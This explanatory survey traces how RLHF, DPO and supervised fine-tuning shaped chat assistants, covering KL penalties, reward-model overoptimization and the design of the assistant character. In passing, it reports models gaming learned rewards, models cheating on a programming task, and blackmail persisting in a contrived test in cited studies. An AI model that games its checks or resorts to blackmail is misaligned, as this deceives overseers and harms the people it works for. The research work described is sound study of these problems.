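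In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Training with the penalty then approximates the posterior, the updated distribution. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text, or picks only among texts tied for first place. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the reward scores texts individually and does not measure variety across them.

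They also argue that RLHF succeeds because it moves the model toward a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. They point out that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while other methods that pull a model toward a chosen target distribution work about as well as RLHF without using reinforcement learning. They therefore question whether reinforcement learning is an adequate framework for aligning language models.

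The mathematics is solid. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof in a few lines and notes that it was already known in research that treats control as a form of inference. But an equivalence between two descriptions can't establish which of them explains the success. That depends on the causal argument, and its first half is weaker than it looks, because it applies to training that runs until nothing more can be gained, and researchers can stop earlier. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$ and doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

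### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. They rearranged it to express the reward in terms of two language models, the ideal policy and the reference. The rearranged equation also contains $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which no one can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels.

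If a labeler preferred response $w$ to response $l$, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w|x)}{\rho(w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l|x)}{\rho(l|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry rule again. In the example with $\beta = 1$, B has become 4.5 times as likely as at the start, and A has fallen to 0.61 of its old probability. The difference between the two logarithms is 2, exactly the original gap in reward, and it corresponds to an 88% chance that a labeler prefers B. If labelers choose B more often than that, training moves the policy further toward B.

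This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a small study, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

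DPO keeps the human comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model from the 2017 paper but drops the reward network and the reinforcement learning, which Shekhar's version of the standard story treats as fixed parts of the method. It also keeps the frozen reference model from *Sequence Tutor*, which appears twice in the loss and is necessary for DPO's derivation.

### Is the base model part of the goal?

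The formula suggests that the policy training aims for depends on both the starting model and the reward. In the later papers, the starting model is a base model after supervised fine-tuning, but most of its knowledge still comes from pretraining. Two laboratories with identical labelers and reward models but different starting models would be aiming for different policies. If so, the claim that alignment methods work because they learn human preferences is incomplete, since the comparisons only determine how to reweight what pretraining has already made likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reward can bring back a response to which the starting model gives zero probability. Language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a long response can be so small that the effect is almost the same.

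The penalty's effect depends on $\beta$. For Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set it to 0.03 and scaled rewards so that one point was one standard deviation. With these settings, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a summary's odds over another by $e^{33}$, a number with fifteen digits, so the reward model largely determines the choice among fluent summaries. The penalty still strongly discourages gibberish. If each of 75 tokens is a thousand times less likely than ordinary English, the penalty comes to more than 15 points, which hardly any reward could offset.

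A more modest view is that the penalty only prevents overoptimization, which is what happened to Stiennon and colleagues' summaries when they optimized too hard against a fixed reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI with prompts and models from the InstructGPT project. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from that project in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the large one, then optimized policies against the small models and tracked the large model's "gold" score.

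The gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve for reinforcement learning fits

$$\text{gold score} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Larger policies gained less from the training but did not overoptimize more.

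Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that, at any given distance from the starting model, it raised the small reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was like stopping the training early. They set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments, although they warned that the result might be sensitive to the settings.

So even the modest view needs qualifying. Limiting the drift does prevent overoptimization, but a penalty in the reward is only one way to limit it, and in this experiment it worked no better than stopping training at the right moment. PPO's restraint on each update was still active and also slowed the drift. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts both Korbak and colleagues' mathematics and this practical finding. The two are compatible because the formula describes where penalized training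 would end up if it ran to completion, while Gao and colleagues measured what happened along the way.

Their result doesn't settle whether the starting model belongs in the objective, for two reasons. First, the gold score rates one response at a time, so it can't detect distribution collapse. A model that gave every user the same excellent answer to a question would get top marks. Second, the gold reward model was trained on judgments of whole answers. In the 2019 style tasks, labelers judged only style, so coherence had to come from the penalty. The penalty probably matters most when the reward covers the fewest aspects of quality, which may be why it seemed necessary with a sentiment classifier but not with a reward model for overall quality.

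DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but has a version of the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Including the reference model in the loss did not keep the policy close enough to it to prevent overoptimization.

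### Moving the anchor, or removing it

The penalty is still a normal part of RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as typical, often with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives the usual reasons for it: to preserve fluency and diversity and to avoid overoptimization. But some researchers now ask whether the reference should stay fixed, and what happens to the objective without a reference.

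*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the frozen reference with an exponential moving average, a blend of the policy's past versions that gives more weight to recent ones. Such an anchor follows the policy at a distance. It falls somewhere between the penalty and a trust region, and the longer training runs, the less the original model holds the policy back. (*Sequence Tutor* had a slowly moving copy of its network as well, to stabilize learning, but kept the frozen copy as its reference.)

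*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* examines training in which each answer either passes or fails, as with verifiable rewards. If $\beta$ is zero, the objective doesn't include the base model, which can lead to "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of abilities the model had before. The penalty also affects how the best policy divides probability among correct answers. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.06, another with probability 0.02, and wrong answers the rest of the time. With any penalty, however small, the best policy keeps the three-to-one ratio between the correct answers. With no penalty, every mixture of the two is equally good, including one that never gives the second answer, and the mixture the policy ends up with depends on where it started and how training went.

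Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the penalty, which reverses one of the largest changes made to the formal method when it moved from robots to language models. The objective becomes closer to the 2017 version, which had a reward to maximize and a limit on each update. Training still begins from the starting model, but the objective no longer includes it.

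## Supervised fine-tuning as a second origin

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons to teach behavior that people can recognize but not demonstrate, such as a one-legged robot's backflip. In chat, however, a person who can pick the best of several answers about losing enthusiasm for a career can usually write a decent one too, and OpenAI paid labelers to do so. The claim that preference learning is effective therefore depends on how much reinforcement learning improves an assistant beyond what it gains from imitating these answers.

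Supervised fine-tuning uses the ordinary loss for predicting text. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The labeler's next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01. The model generates no text during this training, so there is no output for anyone to judge.

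### How demonstrations came back

Demonstrations returned in 2018, a year after "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", in a paper that shared three of its authors. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained Atari agents first by imitation and then on human comparisons, and these agents did better than agents trained by imitation alone in seven of nine games. The 2017 research program had therefore used this order before InstructGPT did.

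In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 "with reinforcement learning rather than supervised learning". They were interested in tasks that lack enough good examples, but summarization had plenty, so they could compare the two methods there. Labelers clearly preferred the summaries from reinforcement learning to those from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. But they did not prefer them to summaries made by copying the first three sentences of the text, which makes the advantage over supervised fine-tuning hard to interpret. In one variant the researchers applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI made this its normal order a year later.

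Stiennon and colleagues used a supervised model for almost everything, including writing the first summaries that labelers compared and serving as the baseline to beat. But they thought imitation was not enough, because the loss doesn't separate important mistakes from trivial ones. It may penalize writing "Thursday" for "Tuesday" no more than writing "happy" for "glad". Imitation also pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the careless ones.

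The results strongly favored reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. At 6.7 billion parameters, training with feedback raised the share of summaries with a perfect score for overall quality from 20% to 45%. Length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods at that size, because the model trained with feedback wrote longer summaries.

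Another reason for caution is that part of reinforcement learning's advantage probably came from the mediocre summaries that the supervised model was trained to imitate. Reddit users had written these summaries for their own posts, and labelers gave only 23% of them a perfect score. The supervised model's summaries got a perfect score 20% of the time, so it had imitated its examples about as well as could be expected.

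### Instruction tuning without comparisons

Other researchers trained models to follow instructions by imitation alone. In 2021, a team at Google built FLAN and the BigScience collaboration built T0. Both groups took public datasets for tasks such as classifying text and answering questions, added written instructions to the examples, and fine-tuned language models on the mixture. An example might ask whether a review is positive or negative and give the one-word answer. Both groups then tested their models on kinds of tasks left out of training.

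Ouyang and colleagues cite six projects of this kind, the earliest from 2019, and say they consistently found that training on many tasks with instructions improves performance on new tasks. FLAN and T0 achieved this without preference comparisons, a reward model or reinforcement learning. The ability to follow an unfamiliar written instruction therefore has an origin separate from the Atari experiments.

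OpenAI used imitation alone as well. It trained its first InstructGPT model by supervised learning and offered it to customers in early 2021, about a year before it published the results with reinforcement learning. (It later released text-davinci-002, another instruction-following model, without reinforcement learning.)

### What each stage added to InstructGPT

The three InstructGPT datasets differed in where the prompts came from and what people did with them.

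| Stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration for each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, then prompted GPT-3, then the SFT model, and the models trained with PPO highest. Prompted GPT-3 was given a few-shot text before each request to put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such text, and the one the reward model scored highest was used. Labelers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion.

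The direct comparisons between models with 175 billion parameters came out as follows.

| Opponent of InstructGPT | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

The second and third rows look out of order, since labelers ranked the SFT model above prompted GPT-3. Their margins of error (four and two points, respectively) overlap, so these rows can't show how much supervised fine-tuning improved on a good prompt. They do show that the third stage made a real difference. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats this result as the point when RLHF overtook supervised fine-tuning, though Stiennon and colleagues had already shown the same for summaries.

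But the 73% doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Labelers wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts used for the demonstrations, while the test used prompts from customers. OpenAI also turned some of the labelers' instructions into several prompts each by pairing them with different sets of examples, so the 13,000 include near-duplicates. The demonstrations were also short, with a median of 18 tokens (about a dozen words) for labelers' prompts and 39 tokens for customers' prompts.

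The rankings, in contrast, were mostly of answers to customers' prompts. PPO therefore had an advantage in data as well as method. A separate test, in which the models continued passages from the web, may show the effect of the short demonstrations. The SFT model produced the least toxic text, but labelers liked its continuations least and rated them the worst at following from the passage. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model was writing very short or degenerate responses.

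The supervised baseline also depended partly on human comparisons. The researchers trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the demonstrations. It began to overfit after the first pass, but they continued because further passes raised both the reward model's score and the labelers' ratings. They then chose the final version by its score from the reward model, which was trained on human comparisons.

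Ouyang and colleagues reported no test in which labelers spent their ranking hours writing more and longer demonstrations for customers' prompts instead. Their experiment therefore shows that ranking and reinforcement learning, together with the new data, improved on supervised fine-tuning alone, but not how good supervised fine-tuning could have become with the same human effort. For the largest model, reinforcement learning also used more computing than supervised fine-tuning, about 1.6% of what had gone into training GPT-3 compared with about 0.1%.

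### A million examples against thirteen thousand

The comparison with FLAN and T0 keeps the training algorithm the same and changes the data. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each dataset. The resulting models did better than plain GPT-3, about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on only the 13,000 prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the content of the training examples. Public datasets favor tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The public datasets probably also had less varied inputs. The results show that the effect of supervised fine-tuning depends heavily on the demonstrations, so one comparison can't measure how well the method works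 in general. Because the test used prompts from OpenAI's own customers, it doesn't show that FLAN and T0 were worse at the tasks they were designed for.

Imitation also returned inside the reinforcement learning stage, in the ordinary text prediction that OpenAI mixed in to protect InstructGPT's scores on public tests. The scores at risk included reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called their loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would tempt people to use less aligned but more capable models. The text prediction enters the objective as a second term:

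$$\text{average}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\; \text{average}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

The first part is the penalized reward. In the second, $z$ is a passage of ordinary pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight training gives to predicting such text well. Adding the second part reduced the drop in performance on every test and raised the model above GPT-3 on one of them, with little effect on labelers' preferences. The model still trailed GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests and on translation.

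A stronger penalty for drifting did not work as well. It cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on the two tests used to study the problem. Using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the reference gave similar results.

### Is alignment only a matter of format?

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. They proposed a general explanation for why so few examples can do so much, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues sum up the finding by calling supervised fine-tuning a "format teacher".

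If the hypothesis is right, the claim of explanation is hard to defend. A thousand good answers can show a model what an answer looks like, but they contain no comparisons and cover only a tiny part of what people want.

The experiments by Chu and colleagues fit part of the hypothesis well. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to reach 24. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling text in which the checking program could find no answer to reward. After a round of supervised fine-tuning fixed the format, reinforcement learning could improve the model's play.

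The main experiment tested what happens when the rules change after training. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. A second task, navigating real streets, used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of compute. Reinforcement learning used a verifiable reward: a program checked the result, so there was no need for a learned model of human preferences.

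| Test with changed rules | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, places as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, places as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The figures are success rates for the card game and shares of correct steps for navigation. More supervised training made the models much worse at following a changed instruction, and reinforcement learning made them moderately better. But reinforcement learning could not fix a model that had already had far too much supervised training.

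This result is weaker evidence against imitation than it looks, because the demonstrations all followed one rule, so a model could reduce its loss without reading the rule. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, varied the instructions during training, and the models then handled new variants well. When the demonstrations also included step-by-step reasoning, the models improved on harder problems, such as larger puzzles and bigger numbers. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) similarly criticizes Chu and colleagues for training without long written-out reasoning.

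The amount of data matters too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of tasks, from science to planning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

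That comparison was unequal because reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem. Hou and colleagues therefore gave supervised fine-tuning more examples to imitate. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on the other tasks. When they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, to match the total number of attempts, it performed equally well. The wrong attempts may have helped because many contain correct intermediate steps.

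These gains are evidence against a strong version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. If fine-tuning taught only format, adding examples should stop helping long before 138,000. Hou and colleagues found that larger datasets covered more of the rare solution methods, and that models trained on them used these methods more often in other subjects.

Format still seems to explain some of the differences. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, one supervised model scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because it didn't present its answers in the expected form. A model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, so part of its lead in "general reasoning" may come from formatting its answers correctly.

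Hou and colleagues' best supervised model did better than reinforcement learning. But 90% of the examples it imitated came from a model they had already trained with reinforcement learning, and the other 10% from a larger Qwen model. Their experiment shows that imitation can pass on what reinforcement learning has discovered, but leaves open whether imitation could have discovered it. This matters in deciding how much credit imitation deserves, because a laboratory with no such model to copy would still need people or reinforcement learning to produce the good solutions.

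### The same comparisons with and without fresh samples

The experiments with cards and mathematics used answers that a program can check. For human preferences, the most careful test is in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025). A reward model learns only from comparisons, so it can't hold more information about people's preferences than the comparisons contain, and letting the policy write new text adds no human judgments. The paper proves that, under idealized assumptions, training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it leads to the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, as DPO does. The crucial assumption is that the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of rewards.

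To test this in practice, they trained offline and online versions of a model to summarize Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used DPO with the same settings. The offline version trained directly on the human comparisons. For the online version, the researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Unlike the online training in the 2019 experiments, this version used no new human labels, because the reward model alone scored the policy's new summaries.

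The online version won by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed about the same with less of the data. A second pass of offline training did not close the gap. Online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

Swamy and colleagues then tested possible explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training barely helped, so the benefit didn't come just from having more samples. The explanation their tests did not rule out was that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Learning the simple judge first narrows the search to policies that score well under such a judge.

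If this explanation is right, online training should have no advantage where judging is no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, the advantage shrank to about one point. In another test, the researchers rewarded overlap with the words of one human-written summary. A judge would need to know that summary to score others against it, and a model that knew it could write it down. Online training gave no advantage in this test.

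This result supports a changed form of the 2017 rationale. People can both write and judge a Reddit summary, so the original reason for comparisons doesn't apply to this task. But a neural network may need fewer examples to learn to judge summaries than to write them. This is the best argument that the learned reward contributes something imitation and DPO lack. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to grow on tasks that need more planning.

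Every version in their experiment used both comparisons and demonstrations, so it doesn't measure the value of one against the other. It also doesn't show how far the result extends to other models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 51 training algorithms on one family of models, with the data and other settings fixed, and reports that their ranking reversed as the models grew. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a more general weakness of offline comparisons, which may not cover the mistakes a model makes in its own writing.

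### Which stage sets an assistant's values

Tests on card games, mathematics and Reddit summaries can show what a training method does when the starting model and data stay fixed. But they don't include requests for advice or for help with something dangerous, so they can't show which stage gives an assistant its opinions or caution. Two other studies come closer to showing this.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At regular intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o labeled each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample of 100.

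Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers quickly. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, made its answers more supportive of immigration. Both times the model moved toward the most common stance in its training examples, although people mainly use these collections to teach general instruction following. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning teaches only format.

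Training on two popular sets of preference data then changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is a slight understatement. On climate change, PPO raised the share of supportive answers by 20 points, and SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, raised it by 27. But the general pattern held across topics. The researchers found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually differed in tone, length or style and seldom in position, which probably explains the pattern.

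The researchers then built their own dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against it. DPO now changed the models' positions substantially. When the preferred answers supported immigration, as the SFT model already tended to, support rose by 53 points. When they opposed it, the model moved only partway toward opposition. PPO had little effect, which the researchers attributed to its penalty for drifting from the SFT model, since a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. Preference training can therefore teach values if the comparisons contain them, but with ordinary data and a strong penalty, it mostly leaves the values from supervised fine-tuning in place.

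The other study, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), examined commercial assistants. Interpretability researchers took the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only supervised fine-tuning on Google's own data, and compared them with the finished products. They measured how often each model answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones, cheated on a programming task or chose wrongly in ethical dilemmas. They also ran 50,000 real user prompts through the models. The two versions of each model were "remarkably similar" throughout, which surprised the researchers.

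This is the strongest evidence that imitation can produce most of an assistant's safety behavior, because it comes from current products and Google's real training data. The researchers warn against applying it to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case removing it would change little. Another asked how much the base models could already do, since the comparison doesn't separate pretraining from supervised fine-tuning. The tests also measured safety rather than how useful people found the answers, which is mainly what InstructGPT's labelers judged.

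In both studies, as in the mathematics experiment, a model that imitates another model's answers can inherit the effects of that model's training, including reinforcement learning. WildChat consists of conversations with GPT-3.5, which had itself learned from human comparisons, and Google's fine-tuning data also includes responses written by models. Supervised fine-tuning and learning from comparisons were easier to tell apart in 2022, when OpenAI's labelers wrote their demonstrations themselves.

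Model-written demonstrations may also pass on traits that nobody chose. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works "surprisingly poorly". The traits included expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. If a trait can persist after the examples that visibly show it are removed, the model must be learning it from something less obvious than the behavior in individual demonstrations.

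## Where the assistant role came from

A chat assistant is one consistent speaker who answers a user over several turns, tries to help, admits mistakes and declines some requests. Imitation and human comparisons both change what a model writes, but neither method specifies a speaker. FLAN can label a review positive without taking on any particular character. GPT-2 learned from comparisons to continue stories cheerfully, but it wrote in the voice of whichever book supplied the opening. People had to design the assistant's character, and much of that work happened outside the four papers of the standard story.

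### Fourteen invented conversations

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described the assistant Anthropic wanted as helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence and doesn't claim abilities it lacks. A harmless one avoids offending people and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb. The researchers chose these words partly because they are easy to remember, and expected the three goals to conflict whenever a user wanted help with something harmful.

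The researchers got a first version of this assistant without any further training. Before each request to a base model, they placed 14 conversations between a person and an assistant, totaling 4,600 words. Two of the researchers had made these up without much planning. A base model continues whatever document it sees, so after 14 conversations with a polite, knowledgeable assistant, the most likely continuation is another reply from the same assistant. The program ended the reply when the model wrote the label that opens the person's next turn.

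jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models* introduces the AI as "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". In one conversation, a person asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, and the assistant recommends a search engine because its memory is "a bit hazy". When pressed, it offers a guess and asks the person to check it. In another conversation, it recites a Yeats poem and warns that it may have misremembered it.

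Although none of the 14 conversations contains a refusal, Askell and colleagues found that the prompted models often avoided harmful behavior, which they attributed to the "personality" that the prompt conveyed. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the opening text was itself toxic, it had a greater effect on larger models.

A long prompt takes up space and computing time in every conversation, so the researchers trained its effect into the model, a technique they called context distillation. If $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ is the prompt and $X$ is ordinary text from a large collection, the new model $p_\theta$ learns by minimizing

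$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X|C),\; p_\theta(X)\big)$$

RLHF uses this measure to penalize drift, but here minimizing it is the whole training goal. The new model learns to make the same predictions without the prompt as the old model makes with it. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would not have the same effect as prompting with them. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, while fine-tuning on that list teaches the model that such lists are common, not that its next document will begin with 64. Contractors preferred the prompted assistant to the distilled one only about 53% of the time, so distillation preserved most of the prompt's effect.

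At this stage, the assistant's training used neither human comparisons nor reinforcement learning. Two of the authors, Amodei and Tom Brown, had also co-written the 2017 paper, but the technique here was different. The authors considered the prompt a baseline and worried that it might teach only an "honest-seeming facade". For example, the assistant might imply that it could book a flight.

### Chatbots at Google and DeepMind

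Google built its conversational model, LaMDA, differently. According to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), LaMDA was trained on informal internet text and example conversations, while most earlier language models had learned from more formal writing. Its outputs were labelled for whether they were sensible, specific, interesting, safe and grounded in outside knowledge, and a separate set of tools looked up information the model did not contain.

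Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared LaMDA with their own work at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They noted that Google used only supervised learning and collected absolute ratings instead of comparisons. LaMDA therefore had much of the assistant role, including a safety policy, without the learned reward and reinforcement learning that are essential in the standard story.

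DeepMind's Sparrow, from September 2022, combined several of these approaches. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that used supervised training and reinforcement learning and could retrieve information. Participants talked with Sparrow, and written rules divided good behavior into parts that people could judge one at a time.

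Jacob Menick is a personal link between Sparrow and ChatGPT, which followed two months later. Glaese and colleagues thank him for work on answering questions with evidence, and the acknowledgments for ChatGPT's launch also list him. This doesn't show that OpenAI copied Sparrow's design. But by the time ChatGPT launched, at least three other laboratories had trained a model to converse and worked on making it safe.

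### Preference learning on an existing assistant

In April 2022, Anthropic combined the assistant role with preference learning. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with a model about any task that can be done in text. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a second version, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers liked dialogue because it is familiar to everyone and almost any text task can be done in a conversation.

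"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes its fine-tuning as happening "purely through RL", whereas InstructGPT had a supervised stage. But every policy the researchers trained began as the context-distilled assistant. That assistant was the only model available when the project started, so it wrote both replies in the first 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness. The workers were therefore choosing between replies by a character that two of the researchers' colleagues had outlined the year before.

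Comparisons then changed this character a good deal. Models trained only for helpfulness became much easier to provoke into harmful replies, while training on comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness produced an assistant that was helpful and politely refused harmful requests. A reward model trained mainly on one of these qualities did far worse than chance at judging the other, so the comparisons had to teach refusal separately. The researchers also gave the workers new versions of the models about once a week and collected new comparisons of the models' replies, which brought back the continuous labeling of 2017 at a slower pace.

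Training on comparisons sometimes rewarded behavior that conflicted with the character in the prompt. In one test, the reward model strongly preferred a long, confident reply to a question about American elections, which wrongly stated that winning takes "nearly all electors". The better reply admitted ignorance and suggested a search. The example may exaggerate the problem, because researchers had written both replies and the reward model had learned only from text by models. Still, the assistant's modesty in the Bangladesh conversation came from people who wrote it into the role, and workers who seldom checked facts had little reason to reward it.

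### What OpenAI changed for ChatGPT

OpenAI described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT. The two compare as follows:

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-3 | A model from the GPT-3.5 series |
| Demonstrations | Labelers' answers to prompts | Whole conversations in which trainers wrote both sides, plus InstructGPT's data recast as dialogue |
| Comparisons | Rankings of several answers to a prompt | Rankings of alternatives to a randomly chosen reply within a conversation |
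| Reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO |

The trainers could see model-written suggestions as they composed conversations, so an existing model helped write the assistant's lines that the new model would imitate.

The three steps, their order and the reinforcement learning algorithm were all the same, so "the same methods as InstructGPT" is a fair description of the formal method. But it leaves out much of where the assistant came from, because a model learns who is speaking from the data. A trainer who writes an assistant's replies over a whole conversation has to decide how the assistant reacts to a correction or a strange request. Converting the older data into dialogue turned its answers into replies from the same assistant.

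OpenAI wrote that the dialogue format "makes it possible" for ChatGPT to answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge incorrect premises and reject inappropriate requests. Answering follow-up questions and admitting mistakes require an earlier turn, but a model can challenge a premise or reject a request in reply to a single message. The launch page compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT replied to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then described the visit as a hypothetical. Both models were replying to a single message, so the difference probably came from what trainers had written and preferred, or from the newer base model. One example that OpenAI chose isn't enough to separate these causes.

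### Selecting a character

Askell and colleagues' prompt worked because a base model could already write an assistant's side of a conversation. On one view, all later training similarly selects a character that the base model can write and makes it more clearly defined and dependable.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) gave an influential version of this argument in *the void*. Base models learn to infer from a text what kind of person wrote it. But in 2021 they had no real examples of a helpful AI to learn from, and the character was only thinly described, so the model had to improvise most of it. In a comment on the essay, nostalgebraist traced the main traits of today's assistants either to early human choices, some of them careless, or to models filling the gaps. Telling the character that it is a language model doesn't help much, because language models can imitate anyone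 and so have no particular way of talking.

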